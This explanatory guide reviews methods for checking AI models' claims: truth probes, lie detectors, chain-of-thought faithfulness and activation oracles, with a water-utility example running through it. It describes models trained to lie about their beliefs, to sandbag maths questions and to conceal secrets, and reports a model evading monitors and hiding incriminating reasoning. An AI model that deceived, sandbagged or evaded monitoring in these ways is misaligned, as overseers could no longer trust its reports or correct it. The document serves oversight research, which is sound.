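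A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 1,116 training sentences perfectly by coincidence, so only its results on other sentences are useful evidence. The probes classified the remaining sentences about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. To check whether a probe alone could produce such a result, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the model's weights with random numbers. Their probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The pattern therefore depends on what the model learned in training.

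At best, a probe shows what the model represents as true, which may be wrong. The labels used to train the probe can also differ from what the model represents. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can check a map and label this false, but a model that never learned where Bissau is doesn't represent it as either true or false. Training on wrong labels also rewards a probe for predicting people's mistakes, as it did with the reporter in the vault.

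### Statements the probe never saw

A probe for truth should work on kinds of statement that were not in its training data. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning the probes almost always gave false sentences higher scores than true ones. These probes may have learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together. Paris and Australia don't, so the sentence would get a low score even though it is true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence well.

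Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on six topics, and the results depended on the model. Probes for Llama-2-7B failed on all six, those for Llama-3.1-8B worked on four, and those for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct worked on all six. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, and they chose one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that a pattern that reverses under negation was about as strong as one that doesn't. Some of the failures may therefore come from the choice of layer.

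Probes did worse on counting. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer sentences were true, but the first probe did not detect it. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and those trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

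The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the direction for simple facts became almost unrelated to the one found without the question. A developer should therefore use a probe with the same prompt it was trained on. These experiments covered models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

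Most probes also have to classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models on sentences about places that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary probes often labelled these confidently as true or false, even with an added procedure that allowed them to abstain. They also transferred poorly between sentences about cities, medicines and word meanings, and in some settings did worse than asking the model. A new kind of probe, which reads every token and has a third category for "neither", handled the made-up places better and transferred better between topics. The third category could matter a great deal for the water utility, because a model may have no information about what is corroding a particular pipe.

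### Finding a direction without labels

One way to avoid misleading a probe with people's labels is to train it without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one is right, so their probabilities of being true should add up to 1.

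The method first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for a probe that makes the following penalty small, where *p*₊ is the probability it gives to the "Yes" text and *p*₋ the probability it gives to the "No" text:

penalty = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + [the smaller of *p*₊ and *p*₋]²

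The first part penalizes inconsistency, and the second penalizes uncertainty. Without the second part, a probe could be perfectly consistent by always outputting 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 get a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 get 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%.

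Swapping true and false throughout leaves the penalty unchanged, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction is "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires some labels, though they also suggest a way to choose without labels.

A more serious problem is that many things besides truth satisfy the condition. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 whenever the question contains the word "pipe" and 0 otherwise, and gives the "No" text the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and neither is ever between 0 and 1, so the probe's penalty is zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe with zero penalty exists for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they also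 tested whether it does.

Researchers gave a model film reviews to classify as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Unsupervised methods then often separated the prompts by their last word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and stated her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. In both experiments, they found whatever difference was most prominent in the model's activations.

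### Right answers for Alice, wrong answers for Bob

An overseer can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for which they could tell the difference. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so it marks 25 + 31 = 66 as true.

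The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and then applied them to Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes, whereas one that followed the model's knowledge would still give the right answers. Most probes in the middle layers gave the right answers, but those in later layers were more likely to follow the output.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's answers a probe closed. The best method closed 89%. In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Here the gap ran from an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.87, and the best method reached 0.79, closing about 75% of it.

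Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. This undermines the main reason for using it, which is that a method that needs no labels can also learn from questions nobody can answer.

Another approach only flags questions on which the probes' scores vary from layer to layer in an unusual way. The researchers used Alice's easy questions to establish the usual pattern. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It worked less well on sets where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting his name.

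The relevant knowledge may have been unusually easy to find in these models, because they already had most of it before a small amount of extra training taught them to make mistakes for Bob. When the researchers adjusted all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, the best method's figure on the hardest test fell from 76% to 69%. Results might differ more for a model that had answered dishonestly throughout its training.

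### Evidence of hidden knowledge

Ordinary models may also have knowledge that they don't express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct answers with wrong ones. A method's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the correct answer higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internals scores clearly higher than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

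In one of the paper's examples, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to write them put the right answer first in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by the probability of "True", did so in five pairs, and a probe did so in all eight.

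Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. These are relative figures, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. But the researchers had to add the right answer to the list, which an overseer who doesn't know it can't do. When the probe chose only from answers the models had written, it was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers and 22.0% for their most frequent ones, so an overseer would gain very little from having the probe choose.

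### The model's own scores for yes and no

Before using a probe, an overseer should check how much the model's output probabilities already reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared probes with output probabilities on 1,200 logic questions. Each question gave a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns.

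Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 600 million weights, answered YES to all 1,200 questions and so was right exactly half the time. The researchers trained a probe on 29 of the 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each form. The probe's AUROC was 0.96. On this evidence alone, the model's activations would seem to contain a great deal of information about the right answers that its output doesn't show.

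The model computes a score for YES and a score for NO before it answers, and the gap between them distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, without a probe. Valid conclusions tended to have larger gaps, but the YES score was always higher. For example, if the gap is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one, the model answers YES to both because both gaps are above zero, but a threshold of 3 would separate them.

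Villuri and colleagues chose a threshold using 29 forms of argument and tested it on the one they had left out. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The threshold was about 2.93, which means accepting a conclusion only if the model gives YES a probability of at least 95% against NO. Setting the threshold so that half of the answers were YES worked equally well, but relied on knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mostly by shifting the scores in the same way. Letting the model reason at length raised it to 90.2%.

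They propose three diagnoses for a model whose answers show no sign of knowing what is right.

| Diagnosis | Do the YES and NO scores separate right from wrong? | Does a probe? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | No | Yes | Reading the internals |
| Absent | No | No | Neither of these |

The small model was mostly miscalibrated, but it also had a little concealed knowledge, which accounts for the difference between 0.89 and 0.96. In versions with 4 and 8 billion weights, the probe's lead over the scores shrank to about 0.01. To test the third diagnosis, that the knowledge is absent, the researchers asked where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. With four to six moves, the small model's scores reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the probe found almost nothing extra. The figures were 0.59 and 0.70 with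 two or three moves, where the probe did detect information that the output had lost. "Absent" here only means that a simple probe found nothing, and a more complicated pattern might still exist.

The probe's success on the logic questions came partly from how plausible the conclusions sounded. A probe given the conclusions without the premises still scored 0.82. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped their roles, the probe without the premises scored 0.59, while a probe given the premises scored 0.92. Anyone using a probe on claims that are plausible but possibly false would need to run this kind of control.

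The case for probes was weaker when the models wrote their own conclusions. The researchers trained a classifier on ten visible features of each answer, such as its length and format, and it predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. With careful labels, it scored 0.95 for the model with 4 billion weights, while the probe scored 0.82. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-finished sentences, so a reader could have spotted them without access to the model. The activations may still have contained information that the visible features lacked, but an experiment needs a comparison like this one to show it. The questions were artificial and the models small, and wrong answers from more capable models are less likely to be recognizable as fragments.

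Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge by comparing how their probe ranked answers with how the models' output probabilities ranked them. Moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the answers, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the result. Features visible in the text could still have helped the probe, and the main comparison doesn't include a classifier that sees only the text of each answer.

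### Uncertainty in repeated answers

Overseers who can't see a model's activations or scores can ask the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and others presented in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "stray current" and "current leaking from the tram line" count as one answer. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, then

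semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where Σ means adding up over the groups. Suppose a model names stray current seven times out of ten, acidic soil twice and bacteria once. The entropy is about 1.16. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 if they were all different.

Grouping answers by meaning helps with longer answers, where the model's own probabilities can mislead. A model may be sure of a fact but split its probability among many wordings, giving each a low probability. For yes-or-no questions, repeated sampling only roughly estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. If the model gives YES a probability of 95%, ten attempts will all be YES about 60% of the time. The small model in the logic experiment would therefore often have looked certain in repeated sampling, although its scores contained useful information.

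The method also can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. A probe could in principle catch such an error if the model's activations indicate that the answer is doubtful. If the model represents the false answer as true, both methods will miss it.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, ask a model for the same fact in different words, formats, contexts and languages, and measure how much its activations change. The measure requires no labels. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly, it was right on 84% of the new versions when its activations were stable and 66% when they weren't.

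This could help an overseer judge whether a right answer will stay right when the wording changes. But the comparison started with answers the researchers knew were right, so it doesn't show that stability separates right answers from wrong ones. A model trained on many textbooks that repeat the same mistake might represent that mistake very stably.

### When nobody has the labels

Hard-to-verify claims are the worst case for a probe because nobody has labels to test it with. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, but they knew the answers to both. They point out that experiments on questions that human experts can't answer would be impractical, because there would be no way to measure progress.

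Suppose a developer trains a probe on statements about pipes that engineers have dug up, and the probe gives a score of 0.9 to claim 4, that stray current is the main cause of the corrosion. The model may represent the claim as true. But the score may also reflect how plausible the claim sounds or what most engineers would conclude, or the model may have no information about these pipes and the probe outputs a number anyway. All of these might have produced the same high accuracy on the pipes that were dug up. The developer can't calculate an AUROC that would tell them apart without more cases like claim 4 whose answers are known.

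Probes may be unreliable on claim 4. They transferred badly to counting cities and to multi-step arithmetic, and judging claim 4 is closer to those tasks than to recalling that Paris is in France, because the model has to combine facts about soil, pipe age, tram lines and past bursts. Thresholds on output scores may not transfer well either. When Villuri and colleagues reworded the logic questions, the old threshold sometimes gave only 63% to 75% accuracy. Finding a new one required either labels or knowledge of how many conclusions were valid, and the utility has neither.

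A developer can still rule out some bad probes. She can hold out the hardest excavated pipes for testing, and add negated statements and statements about pipes that don't exist. She can also compare the probe with the model's own scores and with a classifier that sees only the text. A probe that fails any of these tests shouldn't influence the decision. A probe that passes them all could still fail on claim 4, but there would be fewer reasons to distrust it.

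Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other evidence, as long as it makes different mistakes. That is hard when the probe reads the same model that gave the answer. If the model learned from its training texts to give stray current as the cause too often, the probe will probably support the same wrong answer. The probe can reveal the error only if the model's activations indicate a different cause from the one in its answer.

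## Checking whether a model believes what it says

Claim 5 in the utility's report is that the model has reported everything it found that counts against the plan. No external check can settle this directly, so the manager has to look for evidence about the model. She can start by asking, "Did you find any serious objection that you left out?" The model's answer is a statement, so unlike an omission, it can be a lie. An honest "no" can still be wrong, because the model may have read that a fifth of the coated plates blistered but not recognised this as a problem.

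Three kinds of evidence could help an overseer judge whether a model believes its answer. Lie detectors score how likely the answer is to be a lie. The model's chain of thought may mention an objection that the answer omits. Researchers have also trained language models to translate another model's activations into words.

### Why lies are hard to label

Testing a lie detector requires examples of lies, and a false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a June study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But the training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to produce the words as a reflex, and its answer is the same in all three cases.

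To build a test set for a lie detector, a researcher has to show what the model believes. That is already a form of lie detection, so the evidence is circular. The test set can contain only lies that some method has already exposed, and these may be easier to catch than other lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but probably insufficient on their own.

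Each way of establishing what a model believes depends on an assumption. If the model relies on a claim in other situations, researchers have to assume that it still believes the claim when it denies it. If they use evidence from the model's internals, they have to assume that their method of reading them is reliable. They can also argue from training, for example that the model learned a widely known fact from its training texts and still believes it, but later training may have changed that.

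Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many of these models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable at describing its own behaviour. When the researchers asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, such as inventing citations, it wrongly said it had them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

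Errors in the answer key can also make labels wrong. One earlier test set counted an answer about dangerous knowledge as a lie if the model got the question right in harmless contexts but wrong in a harmful one. An automatic check conflicted with the answer key for 34% of these supposed lies. The checker makes mistakes too, but where it was right, the model may have been answering honestly.

### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

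Cooney and colleagues built two new sets of tests. For the first, they gave trivia questions to 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions, and paired each with an instruction that encouraged either honesty or lying. The instructions to lie included pressure, role-play and direct orders. A model playing a role might actually adopt the false belief, so some of the role-play answers may not be lies.

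For the second set, they trained 13 models to lie, using two Qwen models with 27 billion weights and seven hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to make deliberate mistakes on maths questions asked in English, and another was to treat the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. For each model, they wrote instructions describing the behaviour, collected the original model's responses to them, had another model edit the responses for consistency, and trained the model on the edited responses without the instructions.

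In one example, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery. The model reasons that the user is female and writes "allée", the feminine form of "went". When the user asks whether it believes she is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information.

The researchers kept only the responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But the training had included such reasoning, so a model might have been reciting it. They tested some of the models on new kinds of question, in which the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. Among the gender models, the older Qwen model acted on the belief in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions, which included a maths problem disguised as a job-interview puzzle. Even a model that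 fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because some of the questions have good answers that don't depend on it.

### How four lie detectors performed

One of the four detectors was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the model's reasoning and answer and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.

The other three used activations or output probabilities, and the researchers trained them separately for each model. The Apollo probe reads activations while the model answers. Its training examples were statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive, with the last few words missing, so the probe had to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement was true. The new Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. For the fourth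 detector, the model gets 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer, and the detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that distinguishes lying from honesty. The researchers set the thresholds so that each of these three would flag 1% of ordinary answers.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the median balanced accuracy for these three detectors, along with their AUROC.

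| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 on the two original Qwen models when they were told to lie. Its lead over the other detectors is partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed what the model believed, and the judge could read that reasoning. It scored 0.52 to 0.60 on four older Llama and Gemma models, which don't normally write out their reasoning before answering.

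The two probes still ranked lies above honest answers about 75% of the time, so their low accuracy was partly due to the threshold. If they still flagged only 1% of honest answers, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that it caught about 5% of the lies, while the Did-You-Lie probe caught about 31%.

To find out why the detectors got worse, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model written instructions to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than guessing, so they seem to miss this kind of lie whether it comes from training or instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests the training caused its later decline.

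All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But the evidence for this trend comes only from models told to lie about trivia. Nobody yet knows whether the trend also holds for models that learned to lie in training.

The study also corrects an earlier result for the Apollo probe. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe classifies an answer by its average score over many tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole-answer scores, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

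### One detector for many kinds of lie

Test scenarios for detectors vary a lot, and a probe that works on one may fail on another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and tested them on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. Most of the differences between probes came from the wording of their training instructions. A probe trained with the standard instructions, "Pretend you are an honest person" and "Pretend you are a deceptive person", had an average AUROC of 0.689, while the best single alternative reached 0.721.

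They also trained probes for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these for each test set raised the average to 0.797. This is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Their experiments on artificial data suggest that someone who knows the kind of deception in advance could often get a similar benefit. For claim 5, the manager would want a probe for concealment. Such probes helped most on models that deliberately underperformed, but even there they raised the AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657.

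### A weak hope and a strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they respond to something that only tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that they will justify confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that it doesn't believe it has a certain hidden goal.

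Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reports withhold a serious objection, and the Did-You-Lie probe catches 31% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 31 reports that withhold an objection and 9 that don't, so a flagged report deserves a thorough investigation. But 69 of the 960 reports it clears also withhold an objection, which is about 7%, compared with 10% before the test. The manager therefore learns very little about claim 5, which is about an absence, when the probe raises no alarm.

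One argument for pursuing only the weak hope is that overseers mainly want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model might also have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly. However, a model probably has to know its goal to pursue it consistently over many conversations. Evidence that it holds a harmful goal could therefore be more informative than a single bad action, which might be a mistake. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from the strong hope and that the weak hope is plausible. They did not train any of their models to defeat the detectors, and a model trained to do so could be harder to catch.

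### Reading the chain of thought

If the developer lets the manager see the model's chain of thought, she can search it for objections that the report omits. A sentence such as "the blistering would worry them, so I won't mention it" would be strong evidence that the model left out the problem deliberately. Finding no omitted objections is much weaker evidence that the model withheld nothing, because the chain of thought may not reflect its actual reasoning.

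One way to test faithfulness is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) does this for 16 leading models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. For most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason depended more on their written reasoning.

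The paper's term for the unnecessary reasoning, "decorative", goes too far, because a sentence that isn't needed for the answer can still be an accurate account of how the model reached it. The tasks were school maths and judging whether film reviews are positive, and a capable model can do many of these without writing anything down. It may also work out a missing step from the ones around it.

Another test is to change the facts in the question. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing a factor that the chain of thought treats as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose the model recommends that the utility buy the coating because it halves corrosion. The manager could start a new conversation in which the coating reduces corrosion by only 5%. If the model recommends it just as strongly,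 the stated reason probably wasn't the deciding one.

Neither test reveals a factor that the reasoning leaves out. Researchers look for omissions by planting a factor whose influence they can measure, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of this kind in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

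The utility could run a similar test for claim 5. The manager adds ten documents to the model's files, each with a serious objection to an invented repair plan, and asks for a report on that plan. If the report leaves out three of the objections and the chain of thought discusses two of those three, the model noticed those two and didn't report them. It may have overlooked the third, or taken it into account without writing about it. She can then measure how often the model omits objections she knows about, though the rate may differ for objections the model comes up with itself.

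A chain of thought can also be accurate in everything it includes and still omit what an overseer needs to know. Some researchers therefore measure monitorability, roughly how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites a finding that models can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

Developers can train a model to score better on a faithfulness test, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others. The paper compares tests that change the text a model works from with tests that remove knowledge from its weights, and finds that the two kinds of faithfulness are related, but asymmetrically. A developer who claims that a model's reasoning has become more faithful should therefore say which test the model did better on.

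### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

The judge in the AI Security Institute's study had an advantage because nobody had told the models to keep their lies out of their reasoning, and the trained ones had learned to write openly about their hidden beliefs. Overseers may lose this advantage. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

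When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them in sabotage tasks. OpenAI says most of this evidence comes from tests with such instructions. The company has seen no sign that the model hides coded reasoning in ordinary text.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

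Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation between one written word and the next. According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts were more worried that rivals would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

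### Translating activations into words

A probe answers only the question it was trained for, but an overseer checking claim 5 doesn't know what the missing objection is. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made each oracle from a copy of the model under study. They ran the original model on a text, took its activations from a middle layer, and added them at marked positions in the oracle's prompt, next to a question such as "Is this statement true?"

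The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, and others were about properties of a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after those the activations came from.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with known secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never wrote it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. On models that followed coded instructions while concealing them, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On two of three such tasks, the oracles did at least as well as the best methods without access to internals.

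An oracle that is right 21% of the time gives almost four wrong words for every right one. The researchers can tell which answers are right because they know the secret, but an overseer would not know which to believe. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, usually answer even when their confidence is low.

### Whether the words come from the activations

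A translator can answer correctly without revealing anything about the model it is supposed to describe. If a model reads "United States" and the translator says the currency is the dollar, the model may have represented that fact. But the translator could also have recovered the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency's name from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two small open models and a method that activation oracles build on. On six sets of factual questions, a translator with access to Llama's activations was right 64% of the time on average. Llama also scored 64% when given the original text and no activations. For the other model, the score was 61% with the translator and 68% with the text alone. A translator could therefore do this well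 on these questions without revealing anything beyond what a reader of the text could work out.

The researchers then trained a model on invented facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and gave it only a name. The translator had not been trained on these facts, so it could get them only from the model's activations. It scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In another version, they trained the translator on the facts but not the model. A faithful translator would have found none of the facts in the model's activations, but this one gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each kind had at most ten possible answers. The rest must have come from the translator's own training.

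Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with their oracles, which had not learned the invented facts either. The oracles for open models got about 14% right, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The oracles were therefore reading information that was in neither the text nor their own training. But the open models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so an oracle is worth using only when a model won't answer honestly.

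### Blind spots in the translator

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the model being audited can make it work worse, though a developer might expect it to help. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which each version hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. The table shows how often different oracles named the hidden word, for models that gave hints about it and were trained only on this game.

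| What the oracle trained on | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints, which were harder for every oracle. Probes could still find the word in the third kind of oracle's own activations, so that oracle still had the information but had learned not to report it. This is plausibly because the hidden word affected all the activations the oracle trained on, so using it never helped the oracle tell examples apart. If the utility's model tended to withhold objections in every conversation, an oracle trained on that model might learn to ignore that tendency.

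An oracle's answer about claim 5 would also need a control. Suppose the manager asks a developer to run an oracle on the utility's model, and it answers that the model was thinking about blistering. The oracle may only be repeating a document the model had read, which the manager could have read herself, or drawing on its own knowledge of what goes wrong with coatings. To check, the developer can give a copy of the oracle the same documents and question without the activations. If that copy also names blistering, the first answer is no evidence that the model withheld anything.

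## Choosing and combining checks

The utility's manager can't run every check on every claim, so she has to decide where to start and when to stop. She should usually begin with checks that the model can't influence. Reading the model's internals is most useful when the claim is about the model itself.

### A procedure for one claim

The overseer first states the claim in a form that could be shown false, and notes what she will do if she accepts it. Then she picks the strongest external check that is practical. If a program or proof checker can settle the claim, she runs it. If the claim reports someone's finding, she opens the source. For a claim about the physical world, she asks what a measurement would require, and for a forecast, she sets the scoring rule and the date. She turns to cross-examination and debate only when none of these can give an answer in time.

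Before relying on a passed check, the overseer asks how often a false claim would pass it too. Asking the model whether it is sure is a poor check, because it will often answer yes whether or not the claim is true.

A second check is worth adding when a mistake would be serious and the two checks fail for different reasons. Reading internals makes sense when the claim is about what the model represents as true, or when there are too many outputs for people to review. Both uses require the developer's cooperation and a detector tested on similar cases.

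A claim stays unverified if every practical check would pass a false claim nearly as often as a true one, or if the result will arrive after the decision. The claim may still be true, and the overseer can act on it in a way that would do little harm if it were wrong, for example by coating the pipes in one district first.

| Claim | First check | Second check | Status today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A study found that a coating halves pipe corrosion | Open the study | Search for other trials | Verified for steel plates in salt water, unverified for buried pipes |
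| 2. The schedule breaks no crew or budget limit | Run the script on every entry | Ask a crew supervisor which limits are missing | Verified for the listed limits if the script finds no breach |
| 3. Bursts will fall by 20% | Fix the scoring rule and compare related forecasts | Score the outcome | Unverified until the 2028 repair log is complete |
| 4. Stray current is the main cause | Pay for electrical measurements | If they cost too much, hold a debate and check the steps that can be checked | Unverified unless an engineer measures |
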